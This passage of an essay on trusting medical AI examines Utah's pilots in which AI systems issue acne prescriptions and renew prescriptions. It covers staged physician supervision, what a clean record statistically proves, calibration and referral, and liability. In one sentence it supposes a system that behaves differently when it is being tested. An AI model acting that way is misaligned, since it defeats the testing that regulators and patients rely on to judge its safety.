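They also discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95 percent accuracy. They call it reliable but say that we can't trust it, because a judge who imprisoned people for the curve of their nose would violate their rights. The example shows that accuracy isn't always enough for trust, but adding feeling wouldn't solve the problem, since a warm-hearted judge who sentenced people by their noses would wrong them just as much.

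As with Ryan's sexist employer, knowing the motive probably helps most in situations the record doesn't cover. A patient whose doctor cares about her can expect the doctor to do her best with a problem that is new to them both. But people can trust the wrong person. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but long experience isn't a tested record if nobody checks the results.

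### The Utah prescribing pilot

Utah is now trying to build a tested record in stages. Under a one-year pilot that ends on October 5, 2027, an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*).

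The system can choose only from skin treatments approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The company says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out how supervision loosens. The patient numbers below come from the company:

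| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a sample of at least 10 percent each month |

The state's document specifies monthly samples in the third stage, though some press reports mention weekly ones. Physicians must also review every adverse event and clinical disagreement.

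To leave the first stage, the system must agree with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time and must not miss any "hard stops", which are rules that block a prescription, for example if the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. The company says there must also be no serious adverse events and the state must approve each step in writing.

Agreement is an indirect measure of quality. The system might differ from a physician by choosing another cream that works just as well, or agree with her when both are wrong. Luck also matters when the sample is small. If the state judged the system on 100 cases, a system whose true agreement rate was 93 percent would have about a 29 percent chance of reaching 95 percent. Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few available indicators have too much influence on how reliable a system seems. An agreement rate could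 easily have this effect.

### What a clean record would prove

Suppose that a program harms a fraction p of its patients and that the cases are independent and similar. The chance of n cases in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate of harm that a clean record leaves plausible, we can set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. After 100 cases without harm, the upper bound is therefore about 3 percent. If a program harmed more than 3 percent of its patients, the chance that it would harm none in 100 cases would be less than one in 20.

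| Clean cases | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

These figures are illustrative, not results from the Utah pilot. Even a perfect record over 500 patients would provide almost no evidence about a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. Ruling out such a harm would take about 30,000 cases in which it did not occur.

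How much this matters depends on how serious the harm is. Few people would object if an acne cream irritated the skin of 0.6 percent of patients, but the same rate of permanent injury would be intolerable. A single failure also needn't ruin a record. In 500 cases, it raises the upper bound from 0.6 percent to about 0.95 percent, which might still be lower than the doctors' rate.

The third stage would produce cases faster, but physicians would look at only some of them. Suppose the system makes a mistake in 10 of 10,000 prescriptions and the patients don't notice. A random 10 percent sample has about a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. Harms that patients do notice are easier to find, because physicians review every case with a reported harm.

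A newly qualified dermatologist has no record of 30,000 clean cases either. Patients rely on her partly because she has passed examinations and trained under supervision, and partly because she resembles thousands of earlier doctors whose results are known. A new program has no such predecessors, but its copies are identical, so cases from all over the state count towards one record. The copies also share the same faults, and an update can change the program so that the old record no longer describes it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a draft Utah law would require hospitals to state in writing which version of each AI tool they are running.

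### Where the record runs out

A good overall record may include very few cases from some groups of patients. If only five of the first 100 patients had very dark skin, a record with no failures couldn't rule out a failure rate as high as 45 percent for patients like them. Utah has reduced this problem in another pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately, so a good record with one group can't substitute for a record with another.

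Conditions can also change after testing. A new phone camera might make redness look milder, or a cheap subscription might attract patients who have never seen a doctor about their skin. And test results prove little about a system that behaves differently when it is being tested.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm, or harm that is harder to undo. This sensibly protects patients, but it makes a record harder to build for high-risk uses, where people need one most. A clean record with acne creams can't show whether a system should decide who gets a liver transplant. A hospital could first test such a system on old cases or run it alongside doctors without acting on its advice, though old cases don't show what would have happened to patients under a different decision.

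Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous in pilots like Utah's. That is a real loss where there is little evidence of how well the system performs. But continuous review would remove much of the benefit for patients who can't easily see a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, about one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert", and for some of them the realistic alternative to the app may be no treatment.

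### Alarm and referral

A doctor's alarm at something unfamiliar could help where the record has few similar cases. Suppose a woman sends photographs of a spot on her cheek that she takes for acne. The spot is slightly pearly and hasn't healed for months. A dermatologist may feel uneasy before she can say why, and ask to see the patient in person. She only needs to have seen enough ordinary acne to notice that something is different, even if she has never seen a spot like this one.

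This works only if her experience has taught her what to notice, which takes regular cues and good feedback. Even then, people can be uneasy about harmless things because they are new, and calm about a danger because it looks familiar. A skin cancer that looks exactly like a pimple won't alarm anybody. A physician also has to see the case. In the acne pilot's second stage, a physician's alarm comes after the patient has her prescription, and in the third stage, most cases may never reach a physician.

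The Utah Medical Licensing Board had a similar worry about Doctronic. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Tanner reports that the board wanted the state to suspend the pilot because renewing a prescription requires a fresh look at the patient. Anderson gives the example of a patient whose latest blood test worries the doctor enough to change the dose. A program could handle that case with a rule requiring it to check recent blood tests. The board's argument is stronger for signs that nobody has thought to put into a rule.

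A machine can also refer a case to a person when its confidence is low. For this to work, its confidence must be well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the machine is right. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 patients, with 99 percent confidence for 900 of them and 80 percent for the other 100. If it is well calibrated, it makes about 9 mistakes in the larger group and 20 in the smaller one. If it refers the 100 less certain cases to a doctor who gets 90 of them right, the total falls from about 29 mistakes to 19, and the doctor sees only a tenth of the patients.

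Calibration may not hold for cases unlike those on which the developers measured it. A program trained only on acne might be 99 percent confident that the pearly spot is acne, because nothing in its training resembles the spot more closely. Developers can add a separate check for photographs that look unlike the training examples, but a very sensitive check will flag harmless oddities, and a less sensitive one will miss dangers that look familiar. A doctor's alarm has the same problem. Researchers could test whether doctors or the program are better at stopping at the right times by mixing a few photographs of skin cancer into a large set of acne photographs and counting how often each asked for a closer look.

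Utah relies heavily on fixed rules. The renewal systems must refer a case to a physician if it is too complex, the information conflicts or the patient may be having a problem with the medicine. Patients in the pilots can also ask for a human at any time without giving a reason, so a patient's unease can stop the process. The state says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases. That may be hard to achieve, since patients don't pay for these consultations and the company presumably does.

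### Who answers for a machine's errors

A program that prescribes the wrong medicine feels no guilt, and fining or imprisoning it would make no sense. Ryan worries that companies will shift the blame to their machines, a problem Durán and Pozzi discuss as a "responsibility gap". But the law can decide in advance which people and companies must answer for the harm.

In the acne pilot, every prescription goes out under a physician's licence. The company must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside money to pay claims itself. Utah's agreement with the company and other parties, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the system and bars its terms of service from excluding liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The agreement is not an endorsement of the product, and patients keep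 their right to sue.

By the third stage, the physician whose licence appears on the prescriptions may be answering for hundreds of decisions she has never seen, which could make her one of the "moral crumple zones" Yeung warns about.

The draft Utah law, which the state published on November 24, 2026, would address this more directly. According to Nonalgorithmic, it counts a review as meaningful only if a clinician who can reject the result assesses it for each patient before the patient receives it. Reviews that cover only a sample, happen afterwards, or leave too little time to judge don't count. By this standard, the second and third stages of the acne pilot involve no meaningful review. When a system acts without such review, the draft would treat whoever controls it, including the developer, as a health care provider whom patients can sue for malpractice. A patient could recover full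 damages from any one of them.

This seems fair, because it puts the cost on those who can change the system or switch it off. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, also wants to divide responsibility, with separate duties for physicians, developers and health care organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its proposal also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses require one party to cover another's legal losses, so a developer could use one to pass the cost of its errors to a hospital.

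Liability can also weaken the human check it is meant to support. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues asked 652 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3 percent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to defer to the machine even when her own judgement is better. But when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, only 48.8 percent sided with the patient. Publishing a system's record may therefore protect doctors who have good reason to overrule it.

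In a second study by the same group, about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag. The figure was 53 percent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag. The extra reading takes time, but it lets her form an opinion before the AI can influence it.

Guilt does some things that a lawsuit can't. A doctor who has missed a cancer may apologise to the family and examine similar patients more carefully for the rest of her career. Some families may want her remorse more than an insurer's money. But guilt usually changes only one doctor's behaviour, and it may make her order needless tests for years. In the Utah pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to approving every prescription. This can stop every copy of the program from repeating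 the mistake, but only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to the prescription, and a patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream may just throw the tube away.
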